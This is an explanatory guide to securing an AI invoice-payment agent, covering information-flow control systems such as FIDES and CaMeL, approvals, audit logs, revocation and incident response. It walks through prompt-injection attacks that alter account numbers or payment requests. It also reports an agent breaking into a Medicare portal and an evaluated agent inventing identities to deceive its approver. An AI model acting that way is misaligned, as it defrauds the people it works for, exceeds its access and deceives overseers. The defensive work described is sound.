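In 1973 David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation described a model for US military computers that held documents at several levels of secrecy. Under their model, users can't read documents above their clearance, and a program that has read secret data can't write to a less secret file. Without the restriction on writing, a faulty or malicious program run by someone cleared to read a secret report could copy the report into a public file.

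Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed these rules in 1977 to protect integrity, meaning that data is correct and nobody has tampered with it. In his model, a program that handles trusted data can't read untrusted data, and a program that handles untrusted data can't write to a trusted file. Biba's rules therefore forbid using the untrusted email to update the trusted supplier file.

Dorothy Denning gave such rules a general mathematical form in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). She arranged labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least upper bound, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Software can use that label for any mixture of data carrying the two.

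### How labels combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies Denning's lattice to agents. Its system, Microsoft's FIDES, uses two-part labels.

The integrity part is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The ordering is T ⊑ U, where ⊑ means "may flow to", so trusted data may go anywhere that accepts untrusted data, but untrusted data may not go where trusted data is required. The least upper bound is written ⊔, and T ⊔ U = U, so a mixture of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted.

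The secrecy part lists who may read the data, and a mixture is readable only by people on both lists. If Dana, her colleague Sam and a supplier may read an email, but only Dana and Sam may read a price list, then only Dana and Sam may read a summary of both. For integrity labels *i* and sets of readers *R*, the full rule is

(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂).

Untrusted data must not determine a consequential action, such as a payment or a change to the supplier file. If ℓ is the label of the context in which the model chose the call, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of the call's arguments, the software permits the action only if

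ℓ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

has integrity T. When a call sends data out, every recipient must also be on the data's list of readers.

### The account number, label by label

In an ordinary agent with one model, the email about supplier 318 would go through four steps.

1. The context starts with the operator's instructions and Dana's request, both trusted, so its label is T.
2. The agent reads the day's mail. The mail tool labels each email U, and the context becomes T ⊔ U = U.
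3. The model asks to change supplier 318's account to ACCT-9024. The software can't tell which parts of the context influenced the model, so it labels the whole call U.
4. An update to the supplier file requires T, so the software refuses it.

The policy check blocks every genuine payment as well as the fraudulent one, because the model chooses them all after reading the mail. Costa and colleagues measured this effect with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent completed 98.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks without policy checks and 37.5% with them.

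The remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, in which a planning model calls tools and a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. The software stores untrusted values in named variables. The planning model can refer to these variables by name in tool calls without receiving their contents, so its context stays trusted.

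Suppose Dana asks the agent to pay today's invoices and enter any new bank details. The decision to make each call now comes from her request, and the software can label the account number separately.

| Call | Decision to make the call | Account number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the supplier file from the email | T | U, from the email | Refuse |
| Pay the account given in the invoice | T | U, from the invoice | Refuse |
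| Pay the account in the supplier file | T | T, from the supplier file | Permit |

These results depend on a policy that checks the arguments. A policy that checked only whether the decision was trusted would permit all three calls. Costa and colleagues' test policies didn't check arguments, so Dana's company couldn't use them unchanged for payments.

Strict tracking would complicate even the payment shown as permitted in the table, because the result of a lookup takes on the labels of its inputs. The agent finds the order using an order number from the email, so the order, the supplier and the account number would all become untrusted.

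*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes one solution, endorsement, which lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. Ordinary software could endorse the order number once it finds an unpaid order with the same supplier and amount. Alternatively, the agent could start from the company's own list of unpaid orders and ask the quarantined model only whether an invoice for each has arrived. FIDES lets a policy accept yes-or-no answers from untrusted text because they carry little information. A malicious email could then get a real order paid too early, but it couldn't control the account or the amount.

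### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines the dual-LLM pattern with information-flow control. The planning model writes a program from the user's request before anyone opens the mail. For Dana's payments, the program might be:

```python
for email in read_mail(date="today"):
    invoice = quarantined_model("Extract the order number", email)
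    order = find_order(invoice.order_number)
    supplier = find_supplier(order.supplier_id)
    create_payment(supplier.account, order.amount)
```

An interpreter runs the program and tracks the provenance of each value. Because the program already exists, a hidden line in an invoice can't add a step, but it can still change a value that the quarantined model extracts. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an altered recipient address. The interpreter therefore checks a policy before each tool call. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the policies are Python functions that examine a call and its arguments, then return "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

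The planning model has to write code that handles each tool's output without seeing any of that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, found that tool descriptions had to specify fully what each tool returns, and describes this as a modest, one-time job. That seems right for the invoice agent's few tools, but the job would be harder for an agent that finds new tools on outside MCP servers.

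#### How well it works, and what it costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with "comparable task performance". A later rerun found a much larger loss of task performance. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, with three attempts at each. With its policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 attempts on each of two models, about half as many as with the policies off. They also cite a separate test on workplace-chat tasks, in which CaMeL completed 7 of 21.

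The policies blocked every attack in the rerun, although some runs didn't finish. With the policies off, CaMeL still resisted most attacks. Garby and colleagues explain this by dividing the 144 combinations of task and attack into two groups. In 97, the attack needs a tool or file that a plan for the user's task would never include, so separating the two models is usually enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan already contains what the attacker needs. With one model, MiMo-v2.5, CaMeL without policies resisted 138 of 141 attacks in this group.

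Payments are in the harder group because any plan for paying invoices must include the payment tool. Dana's company therefore couldn't switch off the policies and rely on the separation alone.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never labels the flag secret, even though its value reveals that the balance isn't low. The program can then send an email that depends on the flag. CaMeL also retries failed programs in ordinary Python code that it doesn't track, and an attacker could learn a secret one bit at a time by seeing which attempts the policy blocked. These gaps mainly endanger secrets. They don't mean that CaMeL would miss the false account number, but they show how hard it is to track every flow.

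### FIDES

In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on what the tools return. FIDES is more flexible because the planning model can read a hidden value. If that value is untrusted, the context becomes untrusted too, and the software then blocks consequential actions.

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. They call a task data-dependent if the right sequence of actions depends on what the tools return.

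| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks | Data-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The first three columns of figures show the share of tasks completed without an attack. With checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent, after the researchers removed cases that AgentDojo scored incorrectly or that their policies permitted. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Separating the models therefore prevented most attacks, as it did in CaMeL, but stopping the rest required the policies.

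FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks because GPT-4o often confused the variables and hiding data brought little benefit, since many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context. OpenAI's o1, which is better at reasoning, raised FIDES's result on travel from 41% to 68%. Some of the lost performance should therefore return as models improve. The rest of the loss comes from the policies, which block some tasks no matter how capable the model is.

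The guarantee covers data that the agent passes directly from one place to another, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent emails a supplier only when the company's bank balance is low, the supplier may learn something about the balance just from receiving an email. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would block almost every outside action once the agent had read anything secret.

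### Successors in 2026

Several later systems try to recover the lost tasks without giving up the checks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, which builds on FIDES. Prudentia gives the planning model information about the labels and policies so that it can avoid plans the software would block. With the o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking a person for anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action.

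Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. But if one item is malicious, the user approves it along with the rest. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user reviews requests correctly, so their results don't show how often a busy user would endorse a malicious email.

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that always enforces its policies, and they checked the proofs behind its tracking with software. Its plans can endorse untrusted data, but only through an explicit step that a reviewer can find. With policies on, Randori completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. These results are encouraging for payments, but they come from only one set of simulated tasks.

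*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets an ordinary agent create a temporary copy of itself, called a child branch, to read untrusted text. The branch becomes untrusted, returns an answer in a fixed format and disappears, while the main agent's context keeps its label. APPA also determines what label a call will produce before running it. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step, because a check on the agent's current label would detect the secret data only after the email was sent.

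APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks in its tests, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. That result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.2% for attacks like those tested. It is weaker evidence about attacks designed specifically for APPA.

These systems are hard to rank because their developers tested them with different models, tasks and attacks. For Dana's company, APPA's approach is probably the easiest to add because its basic checks fit into a gateway and don't require a new kind of planning program.

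### Splitting the invoice agent in two

A company can get some of the benefit without tracking labels by following a simpler rule that no single agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. An attacker can email an agent that has all three and instruct it to find a secret and send it back. If the agent lacks any one of them, that theft can't be completed.

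The invoice agent has all three. It can look up prices and bank details, it reads strangers' mail, and it makes payments. A payment can also carry data out, because the recipient sees the reference text. Dana's company could split the agent into one that reads mail and one that makes payments.

| Agent | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original invoice agent | Mailbox, orders and supplier file | Emails and attachments | Payments |
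| Reader | Mailbox | Emails and attachments | None |
| Payer | Orders and supplier file | Only the fields of a fixed form | Payments |

The reader fills in a form with an order number, an invoice number, an amount and a currency. Ordinary software rejects anything that isn't in the expected format and passes the rest to the payer. The payer itself looks up the order and the supplier's account, and never receives the email.

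The form must not have a comments field. If it did, the reader could copy the hidden line from an invoice into that field, and the payer's model would receive it. The two agents must not share notes either, and the reader needs a firewall that blocks outside addresses. Otherwise it could send out the mailbox's contents by requesting a web page whose URL contains them.

A fixed format limits what the reader can pass on, but it doesn't make the values true. Kravchenko and colleagues note that APPA's child branches can still choose a false value that the format allows. The payer's software should therefore check the values against the company's own records.

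The three-part rule is mainly about stolen data, so it isn't enough to prevent false payments. An agent with no private data could still make a false payment after reading a stranger's email. The company should therefore block any agent exposed to untrusted text from making payments or changing the supplier file, even when those actions reveal nothing.

After the split, neither agent should be able to update bank details. The form could have a yes-or-no field for "this supplier says its account has changed". A "yes" would put the supplier on a list for a clerk, who would call the supplier at a number already on file. The company would lose the time it hoped to save on updates, but one successful fraud would cost much more than that time was worth.

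### Plans that depend on untrusted text

Some tasks can't be planned in advance. If Dana says "do what the auditor's email asks", the email has to determine the plan, and no label can distinguish the auditor's instructions from those a fraudster has added. Such tasks make up nearly half of AgentDojo's banking suite.

One of those tasks asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two of Garby and colleagues' tests, CaMeL's planning model wrote a program that could run any tool the file named. With the policies off, this gave the attacker control of the tools again, despite the separation of the two models.

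A company can often reduce the problem by splitting the task where the next action depends on the data. Zhu and Wang give the example of a request to find duplicate records, show them to the user and delete the one the user approves. They would authorize the search first, and the deletion only after the user has chosen a record. Dana could similarly have the agent list the auditor's requests, then choose which ones the agent should carry out. This works less well for long jobs in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

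### Labels that spread

When an agent combines data, the label on the result can stay the same or become more restrictive, but it can't become less restrictive without endorsement or a similar exception. Over a long session, more and more of the agent's data is labeled untrusted or secret until the agent can do very little, a problem researchers call label creep.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how labels spread among groups of agents. The main experiments used tasks of 20 tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive data. Labels spread further when agents had to pass messages through one another. With five agents and four calls that introduced sensitive data, sending all messages through a central agent raised the share of calls labelled sensitive by about 5 percentage points over an ideal layout.

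Keeping the sensitive tools in a few agents reduced the spread of labels, which supports splitting the invoice agent. Using more agents helped too, but each link between agents needs monitoring. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. No layout eliminated label creep. The simulation measured how far labels spread, but it didn't use language models, so it didn't measure how many tasks real agents would fail.

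More precise tracking could also help, because an ordinary system treats everything in the context as having influenced the model's output, although much of it probably didn't. *Sightline* (2026) describes a method that estimates which inputs mattered and drops the labels of the others. On AgentDojo, it removed more label creep than any of the seven methods it was compared with, the best of which removed 38.3%. An integrity policy that used its labels let no attack through. But an estimate can be wrong, and an attacker may learn to make an influential sentence look irrelevant. For payments, it is safer to keep the strict labels and give the reader a fresh context for each email, so that one bad message can't affect how it handles the next.

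### False content

Information-flow control can't determine whether a statement is true. Both successful attacks on Randori used the same task, in which the user asks the agent to make the payment requested in a text file. The attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent endorsed the file so that it could make the payment, then followed the user's instructions exactly. According to Garby and colleagues, other systems have encountered the same case, and CaMeL's developers don't include it among the attacks they try to prevent.

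False content can also reach Dana even if the agent takes no consequential action. Costa and colleagues note that an email could get the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The invoice agent's reader might report that no invoices arrived today, and a supplier would go unpaid. Dana could catch this by comparing the number of forms with the number of emails with attachments, but a subtly wrong summary would be much harder to notice.

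### Labels and policies that people must write

Somebody has to decide which sources to trust. In their tests, Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A real company has no such list of attacks, but it can start from its risk assessment, which should record who can write to each source. Mail servers can often verify the domain an email came from, but that isn't enough reason to trust a message from a known supplier, because a fraudster who has broken into the supplier's mailbox passes the same check.

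CaMeL and FIDES also treat tool descriptions as trusted, even when they come from an outside MCP server. Dana's company would have to review such descriptions before letting the planning model use them, and again whenever they changed.

Each tool also needs a policy, and a mistake in one policy can make the others ineffective. APPA makes gradual adoption easier by marking the output of unlabelled tools as unknown and refusing an action if it can't establish the label that the action requires. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on a plan before it runs, which could find some policy conflicts earlier. Neither can detect that the company has trusted the wrong source.

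If a clerk copies an account number from an email into the supplier file, the software will read it back as trusted data. The company could avoid this by storing the number's original label beside it and changing that label only when a clerk records who confirmed the number and how.

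## Human approval, audit records and revocation

When a clerk phones a supplier to confirm a new account number, the company relies on a person's judgment because its software can't verify the number. That judgment is slow and expensive, and it gets worse with overuse, so the company has to choose carefully which actions a person approves. It also needs records of what happened and a way to stop the agent when something goes wrong.

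### Which actions need approval

Approval is most useful for actions that are irreversible, costly or public, or that change someone's privileges. For the invoice agent, these would include an instant transfer to a new account, a payment above €5,000, an email to every supplier, and a new permission for the agent itself. Editing a supplier's bank details costs nothing at the time, but it needs as much care as granting a new permission because it determines where later payments go. The AWS and SANS guidance that Help Net Security describes allows low-impact actions to run unattended when confidence in them is high.

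SC Media's *Preparing for AI-enabled incidents* recommends verifying money transfers, changes to payment details, resets of privileged credentials and new access rights through a separate trusted channel or credential. A second approver adds little if both people rely on the same channel, because one forged email giving a new account number could deceive them both.

### What the approver must see

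The approver should see the exact action and its parameters, displayed by software that the agent can't influence. If an agent asks a clerk to approve "the usual payment to supplier 318" but its tool call contains a new account number, the clerk is approving only the agent's description, which a hidden line in an email may have shaped. An agent may also try to deceive the approver. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, one agent in a UK AI Security Institute evaluation tried to get malicious code accepted by an open-source project, and invented false identities to win over the person who had to approve it.

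For a payment above the limit, the approval could go through four steps.

1. The gateway holds the tool call and computes a hash of its exact contents.
2. A separate approval page shows the supplier, the account, the amount and the matching order. It takes the supplier's details from the supplier file and shows when somebody last changed them.
3. The clerk logs in to that page and approves or refuses. The page signs the answer together with the hash, the clerk's name and an expiry time.
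4. The gateway forwards the call only if its hash matches, and accepts each approval only once.

If the agent changes €5,400 to €54,000 after the clerk approves, the hash no longer matches and the gateway refuses the payment. The page should also mark any text from outside, such as a payment reference, because a fraudster could write "already checked by finance" in it.

### Consent fatigue

NIST warned in August 2026 that relying too heavily on human approval creates a severe risk of consent fatigue, in which users click "allow" without thinking to keep working. It compared this to an attack in which someone with a stolen password keeps sending login prompts to the victim's phone until the victim approves one. An agent can wear down its user in the same way without any attacker. The approvals then undermine accountability, because the log records that a person agreed to something they never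 considered.

Users of coding agents might face many decisions if they had to approve every command. BeyondTrust, which sells identity-security software, found that coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to about 132,000 user requests, or nearly ten commands per request. The figures come from Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic report on an article that BeyondTrust sponsored. They don't measure how often users would approve a bad command.

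Published tests of agent defences are a poor guide to that second number. The Progent experiments, for example, represented only users who approve everything and careful reviewers, and a busy clerk is probably somewhere in between.

Limiting human review to riskier requests makes each review more likely to find fraud. Suppose an invoice agent makes 15,000 payments a year, and fraudsters try to divert 15 of them to new accounts. A clerk who reviews every payment will find one fraudulent payment in 1,000, and will soon expect all of them to be genuine. If the policy instead blocks payments to accounts that aren't in the supplier file, the clerk can review only requests to change an account. With 300 of those a year, including the same 15 frauds, one in 20 is fraudulent. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 50 hours a year instead of 2,500.

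A company can estimate how often its clerks approve fraudulent requests by occasionally sending them false ones that the payment service will never carry out. If clerks approve 5 of 50, the estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. That would be useful evidence for a NIST-style assessment, provided the false requests resemble what a real fraudster would send.

### Approving a plan

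NIST suggests "flight plans" as one way to reduce consent fatigue. The user approves a set of actions in advance, and software restricts the agent to those actions.

The invoice agent's plan might list 12 payments totalling €31,600, with the invoice, supplier, account and amount for each. The clerk approves the plan once, and the approval expires at 5 p.m. If each invoice needs an order lookup, a supplier lookup and a payment, approving every call separately would take 36 decisions. A list also lets the clerk spot problems that separate prompts would hide, such as two payments for the same bill.

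The plan has to be specific enough for the gateway to enforce. "Pay whatever arrives today" is too vague because the clerk approving it doesn't know who will receive the money. If the plan lists 12 payments and their amounts, the gateway can refuse a thirteenth payment or a different amount. If somebody changes a supplier's account after the clerk approves the plan, the gateway should hold that supplier's payment.

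However, the clerk may miss one false entry among 11 genuine ones that they might have questioned on its own. The agent also has to read the mail before proposing the list, so the list may contain values from a malicious email. Ordinary software should fill in the accounts and check the amounts against orders before the clerk sees them. A plan suits routine payments, and the company can still require separate approval for anything irreversible or unusual.

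### Why agents must not ask for passwords

An agent that can ask the user for approval during a task can usually ask for a password too. The two requests may look alike to the user, but an approval covers one action, while a password lets whoever has it do anything the user can until somebody changes it. A typed password can also spread through histories and logs, as a pasted API key does.

When an agent asks for a password, the user can't easily tell whether the request arose from the task or from an injected email. If the agent needs access to a new service, its software should open that service's own login page in the user's browser and store the resulting token in the credential broker. Dana's company can then tell its staff that the agent never asks for passwords, so they should report any request for one.

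### What an audit record should contain

An approval is useful later only if the company can show what the clerk approved. The gateway should write a record of each request before it forwards the call, then add the result. If it wrote the whole record after the call, a crash could leave a payment with no record.

| Field | Example | What it lets an investigator check |
|---|---|---|
| User | Dana | Whose authority the agent used |
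| Agent | "finance/invoice-agent", with its model and instruction versions | Which configuration made the request |
| Run | Run 3 on November 16 | What else the agent did during the task |
| Delegated authority | Token identifier, €5,000 limit, expiry time | What the agent could do at that moment |
| Request | Pay €4,800 to supplier 318 for invoice INV-2291 | What the agent actually asked for |
| Policy version | Payments policy, version 14 | Which rules applied |
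| Decision | Permit, with the facts used and any approver's name | Why the gateway allowed the payment |
| Result | Bank confirmation 8812 | Whether the payment went through |

Infosecurity Magazine also recommends recording where important inputs came from, when the agent retrieved them and which agent used them. An investigator could use these records to trace a false payment back to the email that started it. The gateway should also record refusals, because several refused payments to new accounts may be the first sign of an attack.

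Recording versions matters because agents change. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that helped decide loan applications for 18 months before the lender replaced it. Two years later, a customer's lawyer asks why the lender denied the loan. The agent's final configuration may differ from the one in use on the day of the denial, so the lender needs the model, prompt, data, tools and policy from that day.

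### Tamper evidence

An attacker who has stolen money may also want to change the log. A hash chain makes such changes visible. If *r*ᵢ is the *i*th record, H is a hash function and ‖ means that two pieces of data are joined, each new hash is

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ).

If somebody changes the amount in the fourth record of a ten-record log, that record's hash changes, and so does every later hash, because each depends on the one before. An auditor who recomputes the chain will find that the fourth hash doesn't match the stored one.

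Someone with full control of a hash-chained log could alter a record and recompute all the later hashes, or delete the last few records. To limit this, the gateway can send the latest hash every hour to a system that someone else controls, such as the auditor's. An attacker could then hide only changes to records written since the last hash was sent. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source audit trail for agents that uses a hash chain. The vendor runs it but can't edit it, and the customer can verify it.

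A hash chain shows that nobody has altered the records since the gateway wrote them, but not that they were true or that every action produced a record.

### The receiving system's log

If Dana asks the agent what it paid this morning, the model writes an answer from its context. The answer may be wrong because the model made a mistake or followed an instruction in an email to leave out a payment. The gateway's log is better evidence because ordinary software wrote it, but it omits payments that bypassed the gateway. The bank's log records what the bank received and what it did with the money, and the agent can't edit that log.

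An organisation that receives requests from other people's agents has even more reason to keep its own logs. In *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, McMullen argues that governments need their own incident records instead of relying on the vendor whose agent was involved. She runs AmanTrue, an identity company, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Her argument is still sound, because a vendor may not know everything its agent did and may have reasons to describe the agent's actions favourably.

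The receiving system's log is also incomplete, because it records the request but not the emails or instructions that led to it. An investigator therefore needs records from both sides, and a shared request number makes them much easier to match.

### Logging without recording secrets

The AWS and SANS guidance recommends sending every prompt, tool call and response to storage that nobody can alter. If a developer pastes an API key into a prompt, that storage will preserve the key too.

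It is safer to write only chosen fields to the permanent log, including the token's identifier but never the token. After software has removed anything that looks like a secret, the full text can go to a separate store with tighter access and a deletion date. The permanent log keeps a hash of that text, so an auditor can check that nobody has changed the text, and the company can delete it later without breaking the log's hash chain.

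Hashing alone doesn't hide short values. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possibilities, and a computer can hash them all within minutes to find the match. If the company wants to compare account numbers without storing them, it should use a keyed hash such as HMAC and keep the key outside the log.

### Revoking an agent's access

Suppose the gateway detects at 10:05 that the invoice agent has tried to pay six accounts that aren't in the supplier file. Revocation then takes four steps.

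1. **Stop the run.** The company freezes the agent's software and saves its state for investigators. Other copies of the agent may still be running, and payments already in a queue may still go out.
2. **Disable the identity.** An administrator deletes the agent's registration, so it can't get new certificates, and blocks it at the authorization server, so it can't get new tokens. The ones it already has may keep working until they expire.
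3. **Revoke the grants.** The authorization server cancels the agent's refresh tokens and any authority it has passed to other agents. An administrator also cancels its credential at the bank, since only the service that issued a key can revoke it.
4. **Notify the services.** The company tells every system the agent uses to end its sessions and reject its remaining tokens.

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework standardises these notices. One system sends another a signed message about a security event, and a companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines events such as "session revoked". Both systems must support the standards and agree on how to identify the agent. If a notice names "finance/invoice-agent" but the bank receiving it identifies the agent only by a customer number, the bank can't match the notice to the agent.

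It is better to start all these steps at once than to wait for each to finish. In the AWS and SANS guidance, containment means revoking credentials, blocking outgoing connections, disabling tools and restricting data at the same time. Circuit breakers, automatic limits on an agent's behaviour, suspend the agent without waiting for a person to confirm the problem. Automatic suspension suits the invoice agent because a false alarm only delays some payments, while waiting for a manager could cost the company €40,000, the daily limit.

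A NIST workshop in May 2026 found that an agent may still be able to act through other tools and connected services after one machine is disconnected, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The workshop report lists credential revocation, and containment based on what an agent is authorized to do, among the areas that need more attention.

The same steps apply when a company retires an agent that has done nothing wrong. Help Net Security recommends testing the agent's access after shutdown, because credentials can keep working for months after the agent has disappeared from the inventory. Cancelling a token shared with other programs may stop those programs too. The company also has to look for work the agent has left behind, such as a scheduled payment or a record that the agent was supposed to keep up to date for another system.

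### Why a revoked token may still work

Many services check tokens locally, verifying the authorization server's signature and the expiry time without contacting the server. This is fast and works even when the server is down. But revoking a token changes neither its signature nor its expiry time, so these services will accept a revoked token until it expires.

If the invoice agent received a one-hour token at 10:00 and the company revoked it at 10:05, a service that checks tokens only locally would accept it until 11:00. The service could accept a revoked token for almost the full hour if the company revoked it just after the server issued it.

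| How the service checks | Longest acceptance after revocation |
|---|---|
| Locally, with a one-hour token | About 60 minutes |
| Locally, with a five-minute token | About 5 minutes |
| By asking the authorization server, reusing each answer for one minute | About 1 minute |
| By asking the authorization server about every request | Almost none |
| Locally, with Shared Signals notices | The time it takes to deliver and apply the notice, or until expiry if delivery fails |

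Checking every request with the server adds a short delay, and the service can't accept requests while the server is unavailable. These drawbacks are acceptable for payments. For reading orders, a short-lived token that the database checks locally is probably enough.

### The Services Australia case

Revocation can begin only after somebody notices a problem, and that can take months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament.

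| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent gains access to the portal (June 18 in the United States) |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent runs |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily check |
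| September 14 | They begin to confirm the vulnerability |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the access and at least another 29 to send the email, for a total of 83 days. Services Australia saw the email a day and a half later. The agency reported the incident to the Australian Signals Directorate on September 15, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the incident nine days after the email.

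OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had used the public reporting page to run instructions on the server without an account or password. The agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor.

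Services Australia had no token to revoke, because the agent never logged in. It could only fix the portal or take it offline, and it apparently didn't know there was a reason to do either. A better-monitored inbox would have saved about a day, while faster detection and reporting by OpenAI could have saved weeks. Detection can be much quicker when people watch a test closely. In the UK evaluation in which an agent invented identities, monitoring picked up unusual outgoing data and staff contained the incident within an hour.

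### The October 2026 incident practices

On October 16, 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. It is intended mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies note that it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

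The document defines a control incident as an agent taking significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Its examples include unauthorized financial transactions. But a footnote treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary directed them. It could be a control incident if the invoice agent splits a bill into two payments to avoid its limit, but if a hidden line in an invoice leads it to do so, the agencies would not treat the agent's behaviour as the primary cause.

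BeyondTrust objects that this distinction is hard to apply, since investigators often don't know at first why an agent acted. They usually have its identity, permissions and action log, which are enough to start containing the problem. Dana's company should therefore respond to both cases the same way and classify them later.

The practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. For the first stage, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting agents' access, sending necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and building ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. They advise organizations to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, and to design controls accordingly. They also recommend running drills and setting up channels for outsiders to report incidents.

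For the later stages, National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises practices that would suit the invoice agent. The company should keep the agent away from its monitors and logs, and preserve rejected tool calls with the rest of the evidence. After an incident, it should pause similar agents, revoke any credentials the agent accessed and rebuild compromised systems. Before restarting, it should test its monitors and shutdown mechanisms, for example by replaying the incident to see whether the stronger controls would catch it.

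Replaying is harder with agents than with ordinary software because a model can respond differently to the same input. The company can avoid this problem by sending the recorded tool calls to the gateway again without running the model. This tests whether the new policy would refuse the calls, which matters more than whether the model would repeat them.

### Outsiders affected by an agent

In a TechRadar opinion article, a co-founder of Mitiga argues that the document leaves victims "dangerously exposed", which is partly fair. Most of the advice is for whoever runs the agent, and an organisation in Services Australia's position can't make a laboratory follow a voluntary practice. But under the practices, organisations should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if those systems weren't its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with incident responders.

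Contracts can help when the two sides already have a relationship. Participants in the NIST workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. Dana's company could require its model provider to report an incident within a set number of hours, to a named contact who checks messages at weekends. Contracts would not have covered Services Australia's case, because an agent can reach a public website whose owner has no contract with the agent's operator. That owner has to rely on its own logs and monitoring, and on any reports the law requires from the operator.

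NIST also plans guidance for a wider audience. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST intends to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, and is considering including one part on cyberattacks involving AI systems and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST may also expand its guidance on log management. If it writes both parts, a company whose invoice agent made a false payment could use the guide whether an attacker or the agent's own mistake caused it.

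## A worked assessment of the invoice agent

Dana's company has to decide whether the invoice agent may pay invoices of up to €5,000 without a clerk's approval. The first version, which was built in a hurry, runs under Dana's login, so it can do anything she can with the mailbox, the orders and the supplier file. It pays through the bank's interface with a key that is valid for a year and stored in a configuration file. The only rules on payments are instructions in the system prompt to pay at most €5,000 at a time and only to accounts in the supplier file.

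### Scope and assumptions

The assessment covers the whole process of paying suppliers over the next year, including the clerks, the bank connection and the third-party MCP server that the agent uses to look up orders. Every figure about the company is an assumption for the example.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Messages to the mailbox | 50,000 a year |
| Invoices the agent pays | 3,000 a year, averaging €2,600 |
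| Bank's limit on payments from the account | €300,000 a day |
| Finance staff check the bank statement | Every Friday |

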